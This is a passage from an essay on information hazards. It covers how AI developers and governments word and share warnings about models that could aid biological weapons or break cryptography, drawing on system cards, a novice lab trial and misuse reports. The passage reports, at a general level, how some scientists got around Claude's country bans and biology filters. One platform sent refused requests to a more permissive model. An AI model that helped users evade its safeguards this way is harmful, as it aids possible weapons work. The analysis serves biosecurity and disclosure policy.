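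Expert 9 favours publicising more. After scientists synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, Expert 9 decided to speak out because the danger that someone would make smallpox the same way was getting too little attention, and governments could do something about it. Expert 9 argues that a skilled adversary already reads the scientific literature, while an unskilled one could not do much with the idea. If so, publicity adds few attempts with any chance of success. The argument is weaker for people with moderate skill, whom the dissenters on the bird flu board worried about, and for unskilled people who might recruit a specialist, as al-Zawahiri tried to do.

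Expert 5 shares Leitenberg's dislike of sensational stories but wants more discussion, reasoning that an honest account of the cost, delays and likelihood of arrest would deter attackers. Expert 8 gets irritated when colleagues find a frightening paper and write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Expert 6 would give national security officials the facts in detail, tell other specialists less, and perhaps not mention misuse to the general public.

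Expert 4 says that much of the concern about dangerous information is overblown if few people want to cause mass harm, or if those who do will not try very hard. But Expert 4 has no good numbers for either, and the historical record does not provide them.

### What secrecy costs

The most direct harm of secrecy is bad judgement. Expert 3 found it hard at first even to define the problem they had been hired to solve, because colleagues would not spell it out. Expert 7 suspects that some specialists have made severe mistakes in their accounts of likely attacks, but nobody outside their circle knows enough to correct them. Officials who have to choose between vaccines, sensors and hospital beds have the same problem if the evidence for a threat is secret, because they cannot check the warning and must either trust the person briefing them or ignore it.

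Secrecy can also leave researchers unaware that their work is dangerous. The Australian government allowed publication of the mousepox paper largely for this reason. Expert 2 says that academics who discover a serious weakness often have no safe way to tell the government, whereas a contractor who finds one must classify it. An academic who keeps quiet leaves the next laboratory to repeat the experiment. Expert 3 has met many young scientists who were worried about misuse of their own research and didn't know that anyone worked on the problem.

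People tend to resent restrictions when they aren't allowed to know the reasons for them, and some stop believing the danger is real. Expert 7 adds that a few specialists have gained great power by controlling what others may know, and doesn't think their record justifies that much trust. Public alarm can damage trust too. Pearson feared that repeated predictions of certain catastrophe would make people less cooperative in a real attack.

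Danzig's most unusual proposal was to discourage terrorists by flooding the websites they use with misleading instructions and accounts of failure, some of them false. As support, he cited Aum's suspicion of an American trick, in Bleek's version of the story. The proposal would put trust at greater risk than ordinary secrecy does, because once the campaign became known, attackers would have a reason to dismiss even accurate accounts of how difficult these weapons are.

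## What AI developers and governments disclose, and how attackers have responded

AI developers have to decide how much to disclose whenever they release a model, which the largest companies now do several times a year. Much of what they disclose is in system cards, long public documents that describe how a model performed in tests and what protections it has. A system card is also a public warning, because anyone can read in it how much the model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

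### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) places it between two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, defines both thresholds more plainly. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons of these kinds.

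Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one. It performed much like Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. The company released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

The word "treat" describes a decision about safeguards, which a company may take without being sure what the model can do. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make such a weapon, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Anthropic made a stronger statement about Mythos 5.1, writing that it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities, although it held its overall judgement "with some uncertainty". Few people outside the field would notice that the first statement is mainly about the limits of the tests, while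 the second is about the model.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card does not identify the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2, and its passage on weapons names no germ or technique. Anthropic has disclosed more about the types of test it runs. In February 2026 it listed those for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which included long virology tasks, trials of how much the model helped people, and a joint attempt with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to draw dangerous help out of the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company redacts. These disclosures give an attacker the conclusion but not the method, which is close to the partial disclosure that Lewis and colleagues recommended for biology papers.

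An attacker may still learn from disclosures where a model is weak. Anthropic disclosed that in longer test conversations Opus 5.5 had become safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. If the results had been reversed, the same disclosure would have shown attackers that it was a good time to try getting the model's help with biological weapons.

Outsiders can check little of the judgement about weapons. Anthropic announced that external evaluators had tested Opus 5.5 before release, including METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. But METR (2026) examined whether the model would speed up AI research, using five tasks over ten business days, and did not assess biology. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary.

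OpenAI uses a different scale, with High and Critical as the top levels. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk, and in August 2026 it gave two updated versions the same rating. Anthropic has also applied CB-1 to models that are less expensive or less capable than its best, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These ratings have become routine, so an attacker learns almost nothing new from one more CB-1 or High model, but would learn something from the first CB-2 model.

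In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in hacking, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It said the public and security specialists should know about the possible shift. If a company made a similar announcement about biology, attackers would hear it at the same time as the hospitals and laboratories that needed to prepare.

### How journalists retold the disclosures

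The headlines about Opus 5.5 focused on its performance, not on weapons. Reuters' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026) mentions the outside testing in its summary. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) begins with coding and price. Both follow the emphasis of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which opens with the model's performance and lower running cost. A threshold judgement seems to attract little attention when it appears in a long technical document published on the day of a product launch.

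A report on misuse that Anthropic published twelve days earlier got very different treatment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five cases of scientists using Claude, the company's family of models, in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The headlines ranged from careful to plainly wrong:

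| Outlet or writer | Wording of the headline |
|---|---|
| Associated Press | misuse "that could have supported biological weapons" |
| CBS News | "possible biological weapons development" |
| The New York Times | "possible efforts to build biological weapons" |
| Engadget | "to further biological weapon research" |
| Washington Examiner | "misused to develop biological weapons" |
| HotHardware | "Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude" |

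The headlines from Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, CBS News and The New York Times include some of Anthropic's doubt. Those from Engadget, Washington Examiner and Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, omit it. Someone who saw only the last two headlines would conclude that people are already building germ weapons with a chatbot.

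Developers cannot ensure that others repeat their qualifications, as a smaller example from February also shows. Anthropic reported that in certain tests two models had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts towards making chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the qualification but leaves it out of the headline.

Anthropic said in the September report that it was withholding the specific biological agents involved, but in the first case it named the virus and the properties that the researchers wanted to study. The Associated Press repeated both. These details probably don't help anyone make a weapon, but they show which work alarmed the company.

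### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

American warnings led al-Zawahiri to believe that germ weapons were simple to make, but al-Qaeda then failed to make one. Warnings about AI could spread the same belief, so it matters whether AI has made that belief true.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The work took place over 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, and nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet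 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: rate forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
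| Core tasks: actual rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The trial found no significant difference, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high.

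Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. That group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

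The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if participants lacked tacit knowledge, since videos show how the work is done by hand. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task that the researchers had expected to depend on learning from a mentor.

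Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This suggests that people who have not tried a route may be the most likely to believe it is easy, although neither group was choosing a weapon.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more time, more training or better tools than the participants did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

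### Newer models and trained users

Models have improved so much since mid-2025 that the trial is now a poor guide to what a novice could do with today's best models. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer say this about its current models. It has also said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

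Trained people appear to gain more from AI than novices do. In a test that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026, biologists with doctorate-level training wrote plans for a hypothetical catastrophic biological attack. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. The test covered only planning, and Hong and colleagues' main lesson is that good performance on paper can overstate what people achieve in the laboratory. A large laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more informative than another written test.

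The evidence supports the claim that AI gives novices some help, and probably more each year, but it does not show that a beginner with a chatbot can make a biological weapon. The concern is better founded for people who already have training and a laboratory, but they also least need a warning to learn that such weapons exist.

### Who has used Claude for dangerous biology

All five of Anthropic's biology cases involve working scientists who had got around the company's ban on users in their countries. Several of the scientists were in state-supported programmes.

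In the first case, the filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which the civilian applicants planned to do at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had added a way to send requests to a more permissive model if Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

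In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help and some help with planning. In the third, somebody used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.

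The last two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, they said. One asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about what the substances were. The filters mostly did not interfere, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

None of this proves that anyone was working on a weapon. Vaccine research and weapons research can look the same from outside, and a scientist may not know what his superiors want. Anthropic says most researchers in the Soviet programme Alibek helped run thought their work was basic or defensive. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Engadget reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody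 "in a comic book kind of way".

The clearest weapons project in the report involved conventional weapons rather than biological or chemical ones. A group in northern Yemen, which the New York Times identifies from the context as the Houthi militia, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The group thus used a powerful model to develop a kind of weapon it already knew how to use. Most violent groups have also kept to familiar conventional weapons, though one case is not enough to establish what others prefer.

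### Has a warning about AI drawn anyone to a weapon?

Neither Anthropic's September report nor the news coverage of it describes anyone who started pursuing a weapon because somebody said that AI had made it feasible. The scientists had careers, grants and in one case probably samples of the virus, so their interest can be explained without a warning about AI. They used Claude because it was useful for work they were already doing.

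This evidence is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. It covers one company over about eight months and leaves out court records, other developers' threat reports and studies of extremist forums, any of which might contain an example. Anthropic also selected its most notable and novel cases, and said that they were not typical. A warning might attract a teenager or a lone extremist who reads a headline and asks Claude for a germ weapon. The filters would probably block the request, and it would not appear in such a report because it would be neither notable nor novel. Anthropic points out that open statements of bad intent usually come from unsophisticated users, while capable ones hide their purpose.

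Developers may be able to answer this question much better than historians of al-Qaeda could, by running the dose test with far better data than anyone had in the 1990s. They could count blocked requests about weapons in the weeks before and after each announcement, and compare announcements that made headlines with those that did not. The biology section of Anthropic's report does not include such a count.

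Even a sharp rise in dangerous requests after a story about chatbots and germ weapons would need careful interpretation, because journalists, researchers and curious people would all test the chatbots. Like the anthrax hoaxers, they would be a large and visible group with no wish for the weapon. A developer would have to look at what people did after the first refusal. Someone who rephrases the request for a week, or moves to another model, has begun an attempt, while asking only once shows little more than curiosity.

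### How warnings about AI differ from Cohen's

Warnings about AI should make passing interest more common, because they name a product that people can try with little effort. They can open it within a minute, and many already have an account. When Cohen held up his bag of sugar on television, viewers had no simple way to act on what they had heard. In 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that a person could try to make something like COVID with a model like Claude Opus 4, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Anyone attracted to that idea knew immediately which product to use.

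The version of a model described in a warning often differs somewhat from the one the public can use. Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Fable 5.1, with strict filters, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. It based its CB-1 judgement on tests of Mythos 5.1. A would-be attacker who tries Fable 5.1 will find that it refuses to help with much of what the warning described.

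The warning also comes from a company that sells the model. The company wants customers to believe that the model is powerful, and a warning that it could replace scarce experts suggests that it is. But the company also wants customers and governments to believe that the model is safe. When Anthropic published its September report, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one of its researchers had just resigned over safety, as Ortutay notes. Attackers may dismiss such a warning as advertising. Or they may trust it more than a politician's warning because the company knows its own product best, much as al-Zawahiri trusted the Americans to know their own weak points.

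An attacker who follows up a warning about AI by using a chatbot also risks being reported to the authorities, because the AI company can block his request, keep a copy and pass it on. Earlier attackers did not face this risk. Nobody found out that al-Zawahiri was reading his old books until a looter sold the computer. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that Anthropic keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. In the first of its biology cases, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and other AI laboratories. A warning that sends an amateur to a monitored chatbot may therefore expose him before he has done anything else.

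This protection weakens as attackers become more capable. The platform in Anthropic's first case sent refused questions elsewhere and used a service that keeps no records. In another case, a Chinese military researcher ran a model on his own network. Developers cannot see how people use models that they run on their own computers. The group in Yemen built simulation tools that work without Claude.

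Refusals also change over time, sometimes for good reasons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tracks models from ten developers using 542 test prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. It found that the same model may answer the same prompt differently on different days. In the month to early November most scores barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. An attacker who gives up after one refusal may therefore have been stopped by a filter that works differently a month later.

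Perhaps the most important difference is that warnings about AI may come true. Cohen's warning was exaggerated, and al-Qaeda spent more than two years finding out how hard it was to make an anthrax weapon. If AI supplies the expertise that Endo and Rauf lacked, an attacker who believes that a germ weapon is within reach will be right.

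## How to word and share warnings about AI misuse

If a model can help someone make a weapon, its developer has to tell somebody, because hospitals, regulators and DNA suppliers cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. The developer still has to choose how much detail to share, with whom, and how to word it. Before sharing anything sensitive, Expert 10, a biosecurity specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours, asks whether it is necessary to prompt action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener can be discreet. The general public cannot be discreet, so a public announcement needs to reach people who can act and give them a reason to.

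### From "this risk exists" to named methods

Disclosures about a model's dangerous abilities can be put in order from the vaguest to the most specific.

| What the developer discloses | Who needs it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons | Voters, legislators, hospital planners | Very little, since the idea is already famous |
| This model passed a capability threshold | Regulators, customers, health agencies | The name of a product worth trying |
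| Its scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Independent evaluators, researchers who track progress | A way to pick the most helpful model |
| The tasks it failed | Safety teams, government testers | A list of gaps to fill with human help |
| Agents, methods or ways round the safeguards that worked | The few people who can fix the weakness | Practical help with an attack |

A company that has promised stronger safeguards once its AI crosses a threshold should say when that happens, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its promise. The announcement may interest attackers, but it gives them no new skills, and it helps governments and customers hold the company to its promise.

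Publishing full scores is harder to justify. A single score means little without a comparison group, and comparable scores from every developer would also help attackers choose a model. A developer could tell the public whether a model scored below, within or above the range of human experts, and give evaluators the exact scores.

Lists of tasks that a model failed can help attackers, but they are easy to publish carelessly because they look reassuring. If a company announces that its model can do everything except one step, it tells terrorist groups which specialist to recruit. Al-Zawahiri was looking for a specialist in 1999 without much idea of what kind he needed. Such lists can also become more hazardous over time, since the next model may manage the missing step. Lewis and colleagues advise considering how hazardous information is likely to become as well as how hazardous it is now.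 The public can learn what it needs from a description of the type of failure, for instance that the model made mistakes a trained biologist would notice.

Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours interviews thinks that people underestimate bad actors and that they have to talk about threats. But the expert would never publish recipes, step-by-step descriptions or "very specific ideas". That clearly rules out working methods, and the general public can do nothing useful with them.

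However, a warning's specificity is only a rough guide to its danger, because a vivid general claim can attract more interest than a dull page of scores. Cohen's demonstration with a bag of sugar, for example, included no technical information.

### Rewriting an alarming sentence

Suppose a company announces: "Our new AI could let anyone with a laptop create a plague that kills millions." The sentence is invented, but it resembles real ones. Here is a more careful version, for a company whose tests support it:

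"In tests without its safeguards, our new model gave trained biologists useful help in planning dangerous work. None produced a complete plan, and we did not test laboratory work, which still takes equipment and practised skill. The public version blocks most such requests. We investigate attempts to get round the blocks and report serious ones to the authorities. Government testers have our full results, and we are asking every DNA supplier to screen its orders."

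| Alarming version | Careful version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "could let" | "in tests ... gave ... useful help" | Reports what happened, not what someone imagines |
| "anyone with a laptop" | "trained biologists" | Names the people the company actually tested |
| "create" | "planning" | Written plans are much easier than laboratory work |
| "a plague that kills millions" | "dangerous work" | Drops a death toll that no test measured and that would appeal to an attacker |
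| Nothing about obstacles | Equipment and practised skill | Corrects the impression that the rest is easy |
| Nothing about safeguards | Blocks, investigation, reports to the authorities | Tells an attacker that he may fail and get caught |
| Nothing for the reader to do | Screen DNA orders | Gives defenders a reason to read it |

The most important claim to correct is that these weapons are easy to make, which al-Zawahiri repeated from the American warnings. Expert 5's example is a story about someone building a weapon in a garage in two months, which would motivate people even if they later made no progress.

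Any description of the obstacles attackers face should be general. An attacker learns nothing new from reading that an attack takes practised skill, but naming the hardest step would show him where to focus his research. Similarly, a company can announce that it looks for misuse without explaining what triggers an investigation.

The careful version is longer, and journalists will shorten it. The headlines about Anthropic's September report on misuse showed how easily a qualification gets lost when it is in a separate sentence. Including the limit in the claim is safer. A journalist can cut "we did not test laboratory work" without noticing, but would have to rewrite "gave trained biologists useful help with planning" to turn it into a claim about people in general.

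Naming an agent makes sense only if the reader can act on it. A hospital may need to know which drug to stock, and a DNA supplier needs to know which sequences to block, but a newspaper reader doesn't need this information. Naming anthrax adds little to what attackers already know, but naming an obscure virus could add a lot. Companies also leave out names for reasons other than safety. Expert 8 notes that people often avoid accusing a country of having a weapons programme because they want to work with it later, not because the information is dangerous. A developer that withholds a name to protect a business or diplomatic relationship shouldn't present this as a safety measure.

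### When a calm warning misleads

Careful wording can falsely reassure readers. One way to check is to ask whether it would lead the intended readers to make a worse decision. For example, if a health agency cancels an exercise after reading that safeguards are in place, the AI company should have told it how often those safeguards fail.

Developers may be especially tempted to cite old evidence when describing a new model. A document about a model released in late 2026 could truthfully cite the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help novices finish the core tasks, but readers would wrongly take it as evidence about the new model. "We found no evidence of serious help" is just as misleading if the test was too small to detect such help, so the developer should add what the test could have detected.

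If a new model supplies expertise that its predecessor lacked, the company has to stop listing lack of that expertise as an obstacle to attackers, which makes the warning more alarming but not exaggerated. The company can still leave out the agent, the method and the imagined death toll, but it can't honestly keep the calm tone of last year's document.

### Two ways to publish a dangerous result

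In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* how they had used drug-design software to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than known nerve agents. They had done the work for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. They did not make any of the molecules or publish a list of the new ones.

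That kept back the most dangerous data, but the idea and the number still spread. The Verge's headline was "AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours". To turn a molecule predicted to be toxic into a weapon, someone still has to make it, keep it stable and deliver it. The paper also warned drug companies that had never thought about this use of their software, and it would be hard to reach them all privately. By the standard of the table above, the paper was a general warning that included one very memorable score.

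In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI-redesigned versions of a toxin would get past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. Nearly all the versions did. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to a workshop that October holding their paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

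Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team then worked to get the problem fixed, using a procedure from computer security in which the finder of a flaw privately tells the people who can repair it and publishes afterwards. Jacob Beal, whose employer makes some of the screening software, asked at the start whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. If someone is already in the room, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The updated software caught almost all the redesigned sequences.

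Once the updates were in place, the team spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts how to share the findings safely. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, after rejecting the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating it. The solution was tiered access, a system *Science* had never used before. The published paper gives a general account, and only vetted people can get the sensitive details. Horvitz endowed a non-profit organisation to set the levels of access and decide how much each applicant may see.

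The reviewers of the bird flu papers had wanted something similar in 2012, but nobody had built it. The 2025 team also had an easier case, because updated software could remove most of the danger before publication, whereas no software update could make people immune to a new flu virus. The evidence is limited because nobody made the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Also, any DNA supplier the team had not told would have kept relying on faulty software in the meantime.

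Tiered access is now spreading from papers to AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out an approach for developers. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI has a trusted-user programme for GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic has one for Claude Science.

This works only for information that is not yet public. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, thinks that redacting existing data on infectious diseases would probably fail and could harm the research and health systems that rely on them. She would instead manage access to the large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. Expert 1 similarly accepts that it may be too late to withdraw published smallpox sequences, but would not publicise the sequences of new viruses that might cause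 a pandemic. A developer therefore has to set the tiers before release.

Someone also has to run the system for decades and judge applicants fairly. A graduate student at an unknown university may have as good a reason to see the data as a famous professor, but far fewer credentials to show a committee.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has advised AI developers to weigh openness about safety evaluations against information hazards. Published test questions can reveal sensitive details, and future models may learn the answers from them, which makes the test useless. In 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, so a member that finds a working method for defeating safeguards can tell the others without publishing it. But the guidance is voluntary,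 and each company decides for itself what to publish.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

AI companies and the US government recently faced the same choices about cryptography. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare".

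Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods or disclose how or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

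Much of this follows good practice. The companies first warned the people who could act, and those people could already switch to new standards that the weaknesses do not affect. The companies also set an example by promising to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The government's agencies wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread" threat, which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which does not rule out threats to particular organisations. Neither reassurance covers an adversary who records encrypted messages today and reads them in five years. For a diplomat or a hospital whose records must stay secret for decades, a threat that is not immediate may still be serious.

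Press coverage both overstated the warning and reassured readers. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, opened by reporting that, according to the government, AI models were "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life", though the agencies had written only about "some cryptography". The article's subheading said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. After the companies' statement, Johnson (2026) put their reassurance in the headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Journalists seem more likely to repeat a plain phrase that fits in a headline than a list of qualifications.

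Withholding the details did not stop people from guessing them. The NSA's guidance told operators which methods to find and remove, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one specialist used that list to infer what the secret discovery might be. Another specialist said that a reliable source had told him which widely used method was affected. Instructions to defenders nearly always give attackers clues too. The government presumably accepted this risk because operators cannot replace a weak method unless they know which one it is.

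Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, thinks the secrecy has done a lot of harm. Academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet, and as he understands it, those who know the details have sworn secrecy. The public has had to rely on hints, and he fears people will rush to replace encryption across the internet, which could take down important systems. "Panic is an expensive way to do major IT upgrades," he writes. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thinks people have read too much into the advisories, and calls replacing the encryption a strategic priority, not an emergency.

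### Goldwasser's distinction

Between the two announcements, Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), a defence of continued research. She supports caution in disclosing discoveries, particularly when engineers need time to assess and repair a weakness, but she opposes slowing the research itself because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, others may find a weakness first and tell no one. In her view, a cipher earns trust only by withstanding determined attacks.

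She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's health, but a recent episode supports her view. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Goldwasser judged that the quantum attack it proposed would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and other cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat. Because the papers were public, experts could settle within days how worried people should be, whereas nobody outside a small circle can assess the secret findings.

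The government may not accept her distinction. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and limiting what commercial users can do. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the agency has already shut down the companies' cryptography research.

Her argument applies only partly to biology. A mathematician can search for a weakness in a cipher without endangering anyone, and engineers can replace the cipher if they have time. An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous can cause an accident even if nobody publishes the results, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software update. But testing an AI model's knowledge of biology with written questions is more like searching for a weakness in a cipher than like the bird flu experiments. A developer that stopped testing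 would know less about its model, while attackers could still test it.

### What the law makes developers publish

California law now limits developers' choice about whether to disclose these risks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Those risks include expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, so the framework must cover such help. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

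The law lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and this ban should discourage both false reassurance and hype.

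New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's approach and also permits redactions, but it requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union relies more on confidential reports to a regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

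These laws resemble tiered access, in which the public gets the general finding and, in Europe, a regulator gets much more. None of them requires a company to publish a working method or the name of an agent. The weak point is that a company can cite "public safety" to redact an embarrassing result as well as a dangerous detail, and readers of the published version can't tell which it has withheld.

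### Warnings as marketing

Critics have long suspected AI companies of calling their products dangerous as a form of advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was weak by today's standards, and the episode made later warnings easier to dismiss.

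A company's warning about its AI can be true even if the company benefits from sounding powerful. The warning is more believable when the company acts on it against its own commercial interest, such as by blocking paying customers' requests or delaying a release, and when outsiders have checked the evidence. It should also be consistent with the company's other claims. If a company tells customers that its model works like an expert biologist, and tells regulators that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, it owes both of them an explanation.

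Companies could reduce the suspicion that their warnings are marketing by keeping dangerous abilities out of advertisements and investor presentations. A warning addressed to hospitals and DNA suppliers should give them information they can use. If it only describes how impressive the model is, it was probably written for other readers.

### Outside checks and familiar warnings

Soghoian's complaint about cryptography applies equally to biology. If a company withholds its methods and results, outsiders cannot tell whether it has exaggerated the danger or missed something. The botulinum toxin that seemed untreatable shows how a well-meant restriction can leave an error uncorrected. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and allowing them to talk. A developer could likewise let independent biologists read the full results and publish their overall judgement, including any disagreement,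 without the details. For that review to mean much, the company should not choose all the reviewers or edit what they write. It should also set a date for reconsidering each redaction, since the details of a weakness may no longer need to be secret once engineers have fixed it.

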